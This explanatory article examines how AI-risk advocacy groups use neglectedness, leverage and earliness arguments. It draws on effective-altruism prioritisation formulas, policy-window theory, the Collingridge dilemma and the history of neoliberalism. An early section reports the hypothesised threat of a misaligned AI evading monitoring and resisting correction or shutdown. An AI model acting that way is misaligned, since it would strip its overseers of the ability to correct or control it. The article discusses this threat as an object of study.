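# Neglectedness and leverage arguments in AI-risk advocacy, and how similar arguments fared in earlier technology movements

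## What AI-risk advocacy groups are and what they claim

AI-risk advocacy groups try to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Most are small non-profits that rely on donations. Some ask for outside audits of AI models or protection for whistleblowers. Others ask for a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, usually under an international treaty. The groups compete with many other good causes for money and volunteers, and they tend to argue that hardly anyone does this work, that a little of it can change very large decisions, and that it is worth more now than later.

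### The risk the groups have in mind

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Existential risks are the subset in which humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, but the groups campaign mainly about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

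On their account, a catastrophe would require three things. An AI system would need dangerous capabilities, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It would need a tendency to use them against the wishes of the people who run it. And people would have to deploy it somewhere it could do damage. Researchers say the second condition could arise because training can leave a system with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, a fault they call misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That fault was harmless, but people who expect a catastrophe think a far more capable system with the same kind of fault would resist correction, because a shutdown would keep it from its goal. Sceptics reply that AI will never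 gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

There is no agreed probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a version of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high estimates. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly different question, so people who attend such events are probably much more worried than the researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. *An International Agreement to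 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his estimate, along with a 2023 statement in which hundreds of public figures called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, disputed the survey's numbers, objecting to how it framed its question. Even researchers who take the danger seriously treat the figures as forecasts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", so advocacy groups in this field are asking people to act on a prediction.

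### Research, insider advocacy and mass movements

People worried about AI do several kinds of work, including advocacy. Technical researchers try to make the models safer, for instance by examining a model's internal components for signs of unwanted behaviour. People doing governance work focus on the companies that build the models. Some are policy researchers, such as those at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who study which rules would help. Others are advocates, who try to get those rules adopted.

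The line between the last two is blurry. A former staff member of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed for lack of money, tries to distinguish them in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (AIS stands for AI safety), defining advocacy as both arguing for a policy and trying to influence the people who decide on it. On this definition, a paper on auditing rules that sits on a website is research, but it becomes part of an advocacy operation if a colleague hands it to congressional staff at a briefing. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, defines advocacy more broadly, as any activity aimed at influencing decisions in political, economic or social institutions, including public education and written policy recommendations.

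Under the wide definition, a good deal of policy research counts as advocacy, so the field looks much less empty. Anyone who wants to call advocacy neglected therefore has a reason to prefer the narrow definition. But BlueDot Impact used the wide one and, after talking to about 30 people in the field, mostly about the UK, also concluded that too few of them do advocacy in public.

Advocates can brief officials and legislators directly. ControlAI's staff briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, according to its *2025 Impact report*. Advocates can also try to build a mass movement that puts visible pressure on decision makers through marches, letters and votes. PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty-based pause, is trying to do this.

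The two methods rest on different diagnoses. Insiders think that politicians fail to act mostly because nobody has explained the danger to them. Movement builders think that a politician may understand the danger and still do nothing, because no voter will reward her for acting. Each could be right about different politicians. In PauseAI's 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes treat the methods as complementary, with briefers making the case and the organised public showing that voters care. In practice, ControlAI also campaigns among the public, and PauseAI's volunteers sometimes brief politicians.

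For years, researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach discussed AI safety largely behind closed doors, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, found no mass mobilisation on AI in 2025. Its article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, names five things that mass movements need: shared grievances, a trigger event that suddenly raises attention, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. The group thought that grievances over AI were fragmented and that the trigger event had not yet happened.

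In February 2026, a mass movement for AI safety was still an ambition. Unrest about AI was common, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion between Hollywood writers on strike over AI clauses, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing reports on the singularity (the hypothesised point at which AI outruns human control). A London protest that month, which PauseAI's leaders call the largest AI safety protest up to then, drew about 300 people.

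### Effective altruism and its vocabulary

The groups borrow much of their language from effective altruism. According to Scientific American, the movement's backers describe it as an "intellectual project" for using resources to the greatest possible benefit of human lives. Its characteristic habit is cause prioritisation, which means asking first which problem deserves the money and being willing to compare malaria with factory farming or AI. Most donors instead pick a cause they care about and then perhaps look for a good charity within it.

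The comparison uses three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few people already work on the problem, or how little money already goes to it, relative to its size. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the most useful tasks, so an extra donation should buy more in an empty field than in a crowded one. Some effective altruists score each criterion and multiply the scores.

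AI came to rank high in these comparisons, and effective altruism heavily influenced the direction of AI safety research, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). People who write appeals for this audience use its terms. The essay on the Center for AI Policy appeared on the movement's discussion forum, and da Rui and Fournes call their work "high-EV", meaning that it has a high expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

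Some critics of the connection argue that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already does, for example to privacy and labour rights. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises the work of others, who argue that the field's ties to effective altruism made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. This second complaint matters for the neglectedness claim because members of a close community may count only one another as working on the problem, and might leave out, for instance, a lawyer who litigates over facial recognition.

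### Neglectedness, leverage and earliness

The neglectedness argument is that few others are doing the work. Da Rui and Fournes call the building of a public movement "badly neglected", and cite as evidence that PauseAI has operated for three years in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

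Leverage is how much an advocate changes relative to what the advocate spends. The Center for AI Policy focused on the US Congress for this reason. Its director argued that only Congress is both powerful enough to override companies worth billions and able to make lasting decisions. If a handful of staff can change one federal statute, they can influence how an industry behaves for the cost of their salaries.

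Da Rui and Fournes write that the value of funding PauseAI "is highest now" because an organisation must already be running when an event opens a window of opportunity, a short period in which a policy that was politically impossible can pass. Social Change Lab similarly argues that it may be too late to act by the time the risks are fully visible. Bengio and colleagues, however, warn that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early, and that waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

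Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a town council is about to vote on a chemical plant, and only one resident is campaigning against it. If the council has already signed a contract it cannot break, her cause is highly neglected but she has no leverage. Suppose instead that there is no contract, the council is split three to three with one member undecided, and two hundred residents have joined the campaign. The cause is no longer neglected, but a retired engineer who joins with the accident record of the company's last plant may decide the vote with an afternoon's work. Finally, suppose the first resident is alone again and the council is still split, but the undecided member forgets whatever he hears before the final week. Her cause is neglected and she has leverage, but she gains nothing by calling him a year early.

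Appeals for money often infer leverage from neglectedness. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* argues that because advocacy projects compete for a far smaller pool of funds than research does, individual donations are "a particularly high-leverage opportunity". A shortage of money shows that advocacy is neglected, but the case for leverage also requires evidence that advocacy works and that money is what it lacks. The argument about Congress is meant to supply some of that evidence, but the writer acknowledges that "we don't really know" whether the Center for AI Policy itself had an impact.

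The claims also require different evidence. Counting staff and budgets gives a rough check on neglectedness. Checking leverage is harder because it requires knowing what caused a decision. Testing earliness would ideally mean comparing the same effort at two different dates, which is impossible.

### Counterfactual impact

Whether a group caused a decision depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its effort. Suppose a group spends $100,000 on briefing legislators, who then pass a law that puts $10 million into testing AI models. The group may report leverage of 100 to 1. But if the law had a 60% chance of passing anyway and the briefings raised this to 70%, the group added 10 percentage points, worth $1 million in expectation, and its leverage was 10 to 1. If the law had been certain to pass anyway, the group's leverage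 would be zero. Donors can see the meetings and the law, but they have to rely on someone's estimate of the law's chance of passing without the briefings.

The difference can also be negative. The former Center for AI Policy employee accepts that advocacy can backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a flawed law. If clumsy briefings had lowered the law's chance of passing from 60% to 50%, the group would have done harm, but it might still have claimed credit if the law passed.

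The same reasoning applies to the donation, which might have gone to something better. Da Rui and Fournes call this crowding out and list it among the ways PauseAI could fail. They admit that it is hard to observe directly and propose watching for indirect signs, such as whether their donors would otherwise have paid for other valuable work.

The comparison is especially hard for AI because the outcome is still open. For nuclear weapons, molecular nanotechnology (the proposal to build objects atom by atom), bioethics (the study of moral questions in medicine and biology) and genetically modified crops, people gave warning early and the outcome is on record. The results also differ, which reduces the risk of selecting only famous victories. But warnings that nobody took up leave few traces, so any such selection probably makes early advocates look more successful than they were, and a few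 cases cannot yield a success rate. A known outcome also doesn't establish what would have happened without the campaigners. Anyone who credits them with keeping modified crops out of European fields still has to say what governments, farmers and supermarkets would have done otherwise.

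## How neglectedness is used to estimate impact

Donors can rarely measure what an extra donation would change, so effective altruists often estimate it from figures that are easier to find, such as how much money already goes to the problem. The best-known method comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, which developed it from an earlier version by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

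### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines effective altruism's three criteria as ratios:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the ratios cancels the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. This is the marginal impact, as opposed to the average good done per dollar so far.

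If a field already has resources R, an extra dollar increases them by a proportion of 1/R, so marginal impact is importance × tractability / R. This follows from the definitions and holds for any problem, but it doesn't by itself show that an extra dollar does more good on neglected problems, because tractability might also change with R. If tractability doubled whenever the budget doubled, the two changes would cancel and marginal impact wouldn't depend on the size of the budget.

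The formula implies a preference for neglected problems only with an added assumption about returns. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources (R) adds the same amount of progress. The share of the problem solved is then T × ln R plus a constant, where T is tractability and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of ln R is 1/R, so the next dollar solves T/R of the problem, and marginal impact is proportional to 1/R when T is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that if one of two similar problems receives 10 times the resources, progress on it is roughly 10 times harder.

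Suppose two equally important fields have $10 million and $1 billion in funding, and each doubling of funding solves 10% of either field's problem. An extra $1 million would solve 10% × ln 1.1 / ln 2, or about 1.375%, of the small field's problem, and 10% × ln 1.001 / ln 2, or about 0.0144%, of the large field's. The money therefore does roughly 95 times as much good in the small field. This is slightly less than the 100-fold difference in funding because the extra million uses up some of the small field's best opportunities.

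80,000 Hours converts such figures into scores, with two points for each factor of 10. The small field would get 8 for neglectedness and the large one 4. It used to score tractability qualitatively, but later redefined it as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. The totals sometimes imply that work on one problem is 10,000 times as effective as work on another. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe differences that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

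### Where logarithmic returns might come from

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a theoretical case for this curve in a 2014 series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. He starts with a single problem that some unknown amount of work will solve. Suppose the cost is equally likely to fall between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 10. In general, if x and y are the lowest and highest plausible costs, the chance of success after z dollars of spending is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x). The next dollar adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), so its value is inversely proportional to the money already spent.

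Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field can behave in the same way if its problems vary enormously in difficulty and the hard ones aren't systematically more valuable than the easy ones. Such a field would have about as many problems that cost $10,000 to $100,000 to solve as problems that cost $100,000 to $1 million. Solving either group would do about the same amount of good, but the more expensive group would cost ten times as much.

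Drug development offers some evidence that returns to research are logarithmic. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that other causes may contribute to this trend. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow the same law.

None of this evidence comes from politics. Cotton-Barratt mentions lobbying as an area where the law might hold, but gives no data on it. He also warns that the approximation can fail at the very start of a field, which is where AI-risk advocates say they are. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that in young scientific fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the number of all contributors. If both fields in the example followed one square-root curve, the extra million would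 do about 10 times as much good in the small field, not 95 times. The small field would still be better, but a donor with other reasons to prefer the large one might then reasonably choose it.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, makes the general objection that the more work a problem needs, the more slowly its easy tasks should run out. Building a robust system of global governance takes far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, so a given sum spent on governance should use up a smaller share of the available work. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld 2017) similarly points out that returns curves differ in scale and shape, so nobody can infer marginal impact from a budget alone.

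Anyone using the formula can allow for this by adjusting tractability, but many treat tractability as varying much less than neglectedness. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, defends this by assuming that doubling the resources for a typical problem would solve 10% of it. Solving 10% of a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even on something as hard as starting a Mars colony. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie within a 100-fold range, whereas the neglectedness scores span a factor of a million.

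The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it can't be evidence for them. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible, problems that nobody has a plan for, and jobs such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard, where the last load takes as much work to remove as the first. Cotton-Barratt's model reproduced importance, tractability and neglectedness without his intending it to, and he took this as some evidence that the framework is robust. The evidence is fairly weak, since he built the logarithmic curve into the model.

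### When nothing counts until the end

Many political goals are all or nothing. *Against neglectedness* uses the term "clustered value problems" for cases in which progress does little or no good until everything is in place. For example, a bill that falls one vote short of a majority changes the law no more than a bill with no votes.

Suppose the two fields in the example are campaigns for equally valuable laws, each of which needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100, and each further vote costs $1 million to win. The campaign that has spent $10 million has 41 votes, so an extra million would leave it nine votes short. The campaign that has spent $1 billion has 50 votes, so an extra million would pass its law. The extra money therefore does far more good in the crowded field. Returns also increase within the small campaign, because its next nine votes have no effect unless it also wins a tenth.

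This reversal depends on knowing what a majority costs. Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, considers the case where nobody knows, and suggests that some policy changes may be like this. Suppose that, before the small campaign begins, its law might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with an equal chance of falling in each tenfold range, as before. Raising the planned total from $10 million to $11 million then raises the chance of success by ln 1.1 / ln 1,000, or about 1.4 percentage points, the same figure that logarithmic returns gave in the original example. There is still a threshold, but because nobody knows where it is, expected returns diminish smoothly and neglectedness matters again.

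Campaigners usually don't know exactly how much passing a law will cost, but they can estimate it by counting votes. Suppose their count suggests a cost between $15 million and $25 million, with every figure in that range equally likely. An extra $1 million makes no difference if it brings the campaign's final total to $11 million, but it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of passage if it raises the total from $16 million to $17 million. A donor therefore needs to know how much everyone will have spent by the time of the vote, which current budgets don't reliably predict.

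A commenter on Kwa's essay points out that nobody had spent anything on a COVID vaccine when the disease emerged, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have gotten a vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The commenter calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", a starting guess for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, which they should abandon as they learn more. The first million could still be worth giving if it attracted the rest of the money, but that is an argument for acting early and needs its own evidence.

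Thresholds can also lead people to exaggerate their own importance. Moorhouse describes an appeal in which the world is not quite on track to solve a problem and one more push would secure the full value of a solution. If the estimate of the problem's difficulty could be wrong by a factor of ten, the push will probably be either unnecessary or too small. It may still be worth making for the small increase in the chance of success.

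Returns can also increase because starting work costs money. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) writes that when he looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, he at first thought it an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on either. He later saw it as a disadvantage too, because whoever goes first has to pay the set-up costs. In a comment on the post, a reader quotes Oesterheld's view that many interventions have increasing returns at first, as people learn and specialise. 80,000 Hours accepts that this can happen when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, although it expects diminishing returns in broad areas. An advocacy group that says almost nobody else does its work may therefore be in the range where the usual formula is least reliable.

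Donny Feng thinks increasing returns extend much further. He argues that most real-world returns follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off, and he lists passing legislation among the investments that achieve little until late. His main example is solar power, which attracts enormous sums but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He argues that further investment makes earlier investment more useful, for instance by paying for grid storage.

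Cotton-Barratt draws nearly the opposite conclusion from production costs. Each doubling of output tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, which he reads as a sign of logarithmic returns. The two views are compatible, because whether returns diminish depends partly on what one counts as progress. The price of solar panels could fall by the same percentage with each doubling of output, while the amount of coal they displace jumps once they become cheaper than coal. A campaign can likewise look very different depending on whether one counts legislators persuaded or laws passed.

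### Fields that are empty for a reason

80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* specifies that neglectedness is a weak guide when the other people have similar values, are well informed and somewhat rational. For example, if ten sensible foundations have examined a project and turned it down, the eleventh should take that into account.

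Research on preventing ageing gets little money for the size of the problem, and 80,000 Hours thinks one reason is that many scientists consider it very hard. Sometimes donors can't find an organisation to fund. One commenter on Kwa's essay considered donating to adaptation to extreme heat but rejected the area after finding no organisation that worked on it.

Advocates who appeal to neglectedness need to explain why funders have stayed away. 80,000 Hours often argues that society undervalues future generations, which leaves good opportunities for people who care about them. This explanation is less convincing for a catastrophe that could also kill people alive today, because they have selfish reasons to prevent it. Funders might be misjudging the risk, or each might be waiting for someone else to pay.

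Funders might also think the work could backfire. Another commenter on Kwa's essay recalls Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), saying that almost all the AI interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If that is true of a project, its lack of money is not a reason to fund it.

### What to count

The formula overstates impact if people assess importance for a broad problem and neglectedness for a narrow one. Suppose an advocacy group defines importance as the value of preventing an AI catastrophe but counts only the $10 million a year spent on advocacy. If researchers spend another $190 million a year trying to prevent the same catastrophe, R should be $200 million, and the group's estimate of its impact is 20 times as high as it should be. The group could use $10 million for R if it limited importance to the part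 of the danger that advocacy could remove.

80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it, so someone who wanted a high score could get one by defining a problem more narrowly. People can also contribute to solving a problem without meaning to. For example, most progress against ageing has probably come from general biomedical research, which 80,000 Hours doesn't count when it scores neglectedness. It tries to correct for this by giving such problems a lower tractability score, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

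In politics, people on opposing sides of an issue both spend money on it. *Against neglectedness* notes that some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it. Even if their efforts cancelled out exactly, counting the resources of both groups would make climate change look less neglected.

Suppose, as a simple model, that a campaign's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on both sides, and that its opponents spend $100 million. An extra $1 million adds about 0.97 percentage points to the chance of a campaign that has $1 million, and about 0.82 points to the chance of one that has $10 million. If returns were logarithmic, the extra money would help the smaller campaign about seven times as much as the larger one. Real contests are more complicated, but when the opposition is this large, a campaign's small budget is a poor guide to how much the next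 donation will help.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Moorhouse imagines a box that is equally likely to contain a nearly impossible puzzle that pays $1,000 or a trivial one that pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, so multiplying them values an attempt at about $250. An attempt is actually worth about $1, because the $1,000 prize is for the puzzle that is nearly impossible to solve. Estimates for AI could go wrong in the same way if a catastrophe is most likely in the futures where it is hardest to prevent.

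### Neglectedness as one clue among several

*Against neglectedness* concludes that even a brief look at what people could do in a field is better evidence than how neglected it is. The essay criticises 80,000 Hours for citing the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government spends on climate change as an argument against working on it. A crowded field can still contain neglected areas. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only four appear to focus on factory farming, by the essay's count. The essay also objects to the algebra because the middle terms cancel, so putting the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones* in both the numerator and the denominator would give the same answer.

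A defender replies in the comments that the middle terms are useful because people find the parts easier to estimate than the whole. It may be hard to say what another $1,000 would achieve, but one can look up a budget and roughly guess what doubling it would do. Another commenter argues that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work, so a newcomer's counterfactual impact is smaller. The essay's writer answers that this depends on what share of the people it needs the field already has. A newcomer is easier to replace in a field with half the people it needs than in one with a third, even if the second field employs far more people.

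80,000 Hours considers other evidence besides the scores, and agrees that measuring cost-effectiveness directly is sensible where the data exist. It gives political advocacy as an example where this is extremely hard, because circumstances keep shifting. Advocates therefore have a fair reason to fall back on neglectedness, but politics is also full of thresholds and opponents, which make neglectedness a worse guide.

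Researchers at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, have proposed a more modest version. They define tractability as the share of a problem solved by the next unit of resources, so neglectedness is one of several things that determine tractability rather than a separate factor to multiply by. They first rank problems by importance relative to the resources already devoted to them. They then judge whether political opposition, the incentives to solve each problem and the amount of coordination it needs are enough to overturn the ranking. Nuclear power, for instance, receives less attention than renewable energy but may be less popular at any level of funding.

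This version doesn't produce a single score, and it still relies on diminishing returns for its initial ranking. But it makes clear that neglect is only a reason to investigate a field further. If a donor can already estimate how much a group's briefings would raise a law's chance of passing, they don't need to know how much money the field has.

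## Why acting early might multiply an advocate's effect

A donor who can estimate how much a campaign will raise a law's chance of passing can work out the campaign's leverage directly. It is harder to say whether the same money would achieve more if the campaign began years before anyone expects the harm.

### The leverage calculation

In a hypothetical case, a group spends $1 million campaigning for a $1 billion public programme to test AI models, and raises the chance that the legislature will fund it by 0.5 percentage points. That adds $5 million to the programme's expected funding, a leverage of 5 to 1. The campaign would break even at 0.1 points, and at 0.05 points it would add $500,000, half of what the group spent. If a backlash lowered the chance by 0.5 points, the campaign would reduce the programme's expected funding by $5 million.

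A campaign that will probably help can still be a poor bet. Suppose it has a 70% chance of raising the programme's prospects by one point and a 30% chance of lowering them by two. On average it adds 0.1 points, just enough to break even.

Donors have no practical way to check changes this small. To tell a 10% chance of passage from a 10.5% chance, someone would have to compare tens of thousands of similar bills, so a group with leverage of 5 to 1 would look the same to its donors as one with leverage of 0.5 to 1. The ratio also measures how much money a group moves, not how much good the money does. If officials would spend the money half as well as the group's donors, the group would have to raise the chance of passage by 0.2 percentage points to break even.

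An early start could improve these figures if officials have not yet committed and are easier to sway, or if the group uses its first million dollars to recruit people who later give three million more. It could also waste the money if the group campaigns for the wrong programme.

### Which work gains from an early start

In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, weighed the case for working early against the case for waiting. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

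Growth, self-improvement and course-setting favour an early start. Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Invested money might double in two or three decades, but Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the movement has reached everyone who is easy to reach. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence, which are worth more to people who have longer to use them. Course-setting means discovering that a movement has the wrong priorities and changing them, and every year of delay adds another year of misdirected work. Ord adds, with less confidence, that some research has to go through a long series of stages, which extra people can't do all at once.

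He guesses, without data for either figure, that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that labour spent on growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value.

Advocacy includes both building resources and working directly on the problem. Ord counts political influence and committed supporters as general-purpose resources, which people can redirect once they see the danger more clearly. A legislator's trust is one such resource. Lobbying for a particular rule about particular AI models is direct work, so nearsightedness reduces its value the most. Ord also warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

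In 2014 Ord expected a long wait. He cited a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives his own median for transformative AI as 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks people should plan for the whole range rather than pick a date within it.

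An advocate can discount the value of a slow project by the chance that it will finish too late. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time. Building a movement is one of his examples of a slow option. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income throughout their careers, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

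He accepts that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. A commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that most people should plan for AI to arrive soon because those scenarios are more dangerous and a world that has hardly changed is easier to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group where MacAskill works, questions this as a general rule. If the effective altruism movement kept growing at its historical 10–25% a year, its resources would grow to between 2.6 and 9.3 times their current level in a decade, although governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then too. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers should plan for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, but funders may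 do more good by planning for about 2035, since new organisations take time to put large sums to use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators also have trouble seeing far ahead. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that people can easily steer a technology only while they know too little about its effects to justify steering it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

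Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harm is well known, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well.

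The dilemma only partly supports early advocacy, because a campaigner in 1908 who could influence every legislator would still not have known what to ask for. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks our knowledge of most technologies' consequences falls between ignorance and certainty. The consequences of the electric car, for instance, were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908.

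Later experience has been better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years and concludes that industrial democracies controlled many such risks well, though often late. For example, governments made manufacturers clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the roads. Such control worked best when a technology was new but did its damage in a familiar way, such as through exhaust gases. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has done far less harm than people feared in the 1970s.

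*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds control harder when the harm arises in a new way, when it depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions. Regulating late is tolerable only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. Regulators could not catch up after an irreversible catastrophe. This is the best reason to act early on AI, but it also means that nobody can learn from a first catastrophe how to write the rules.

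### Policy windows

Advocates could partly escape the dilemma by preparing early and waiting until later to ask for action. The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of how the US federal government adopts policies explains why this might work. He described problems, solutions and politics as separate streams that come together in a window of opportunity, when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it.

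According to the Commons Library, a policy window can open when the government changes, the national mood shifts or a problem is newly recognised. Trigger events, such as those that helped the European campaign against genetically modified crops, can draw attention to a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so somebody needs to have prepared one in advance. Successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Kingdon puts it (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). PauseAI uses the same reasoning when it asks for money before a trigger event.

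A group also has to spend money to stay ready when no window is open. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it spends $500,000 a year for five years, and that each year there is a 10% chance that a window opens. If one does, the group's readiness adds two percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion programme, worth $20 million in expectation. The chance of at least one window in five years is about 41%, so the group moves an expected $8.2 million or so for the $2.5 million it spends, with a 59% chance that it spends the full amount without a window opening. If the yearly chance is 2%, the group moves an expected $1.9 million or so, less than it spends.

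Cairney and Zahariadis write that most policy windows close before anyone can exploit them, though nobody knows the real figures. A window is also easier to recognise after someone has got a law through it than when a prepared group has waited for years and given up. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, complain that most studies applying Kingdon's ideas engage only superficially with broader theories of policy.

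Kingdon compared advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that the opportunity matters more than the advocate. He was also writing about Washington, where advocates need a long time to win support for an idea. Policy & Politics' *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) points out that advocates in smaller political systems or other countries have more chance to import a ready-made solution. Preparing years ahead is probably worth less there.

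### Neoliberalism as a prepared movement

Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation, privatisation and limited government, is a good test because its advocates organised for decades before they had a chance to change policy. Luke Muehlhauser recounts this history in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 1938, 26 scholars and thinkers met to discuss a book by the journalist Walter Lippmann and look for a path between laissez-faire and socialism. The Second World War interrupted their work, but the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 to continue it. He persuaded many thinkers and funders to cultivate sympathetic academics, journalists and think-tank analysts over the long term instead of pursuing quick political victories.

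Neoliberals were out of favour until the 1970s, when high inflation coincided with economic stagnation and the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates collapsed. Many people concluded that Keynesian economics, which gave governments a large part in managing demand, had failed. The neoliberals had an alternative ready and supporters in universities and government. Economists known as the Chicago Boys remade Chile's economy, and Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan came to power. People often blame neoliberalism for the 2008 financial crisis, but no rival system was ready to replace it and it remained influential.

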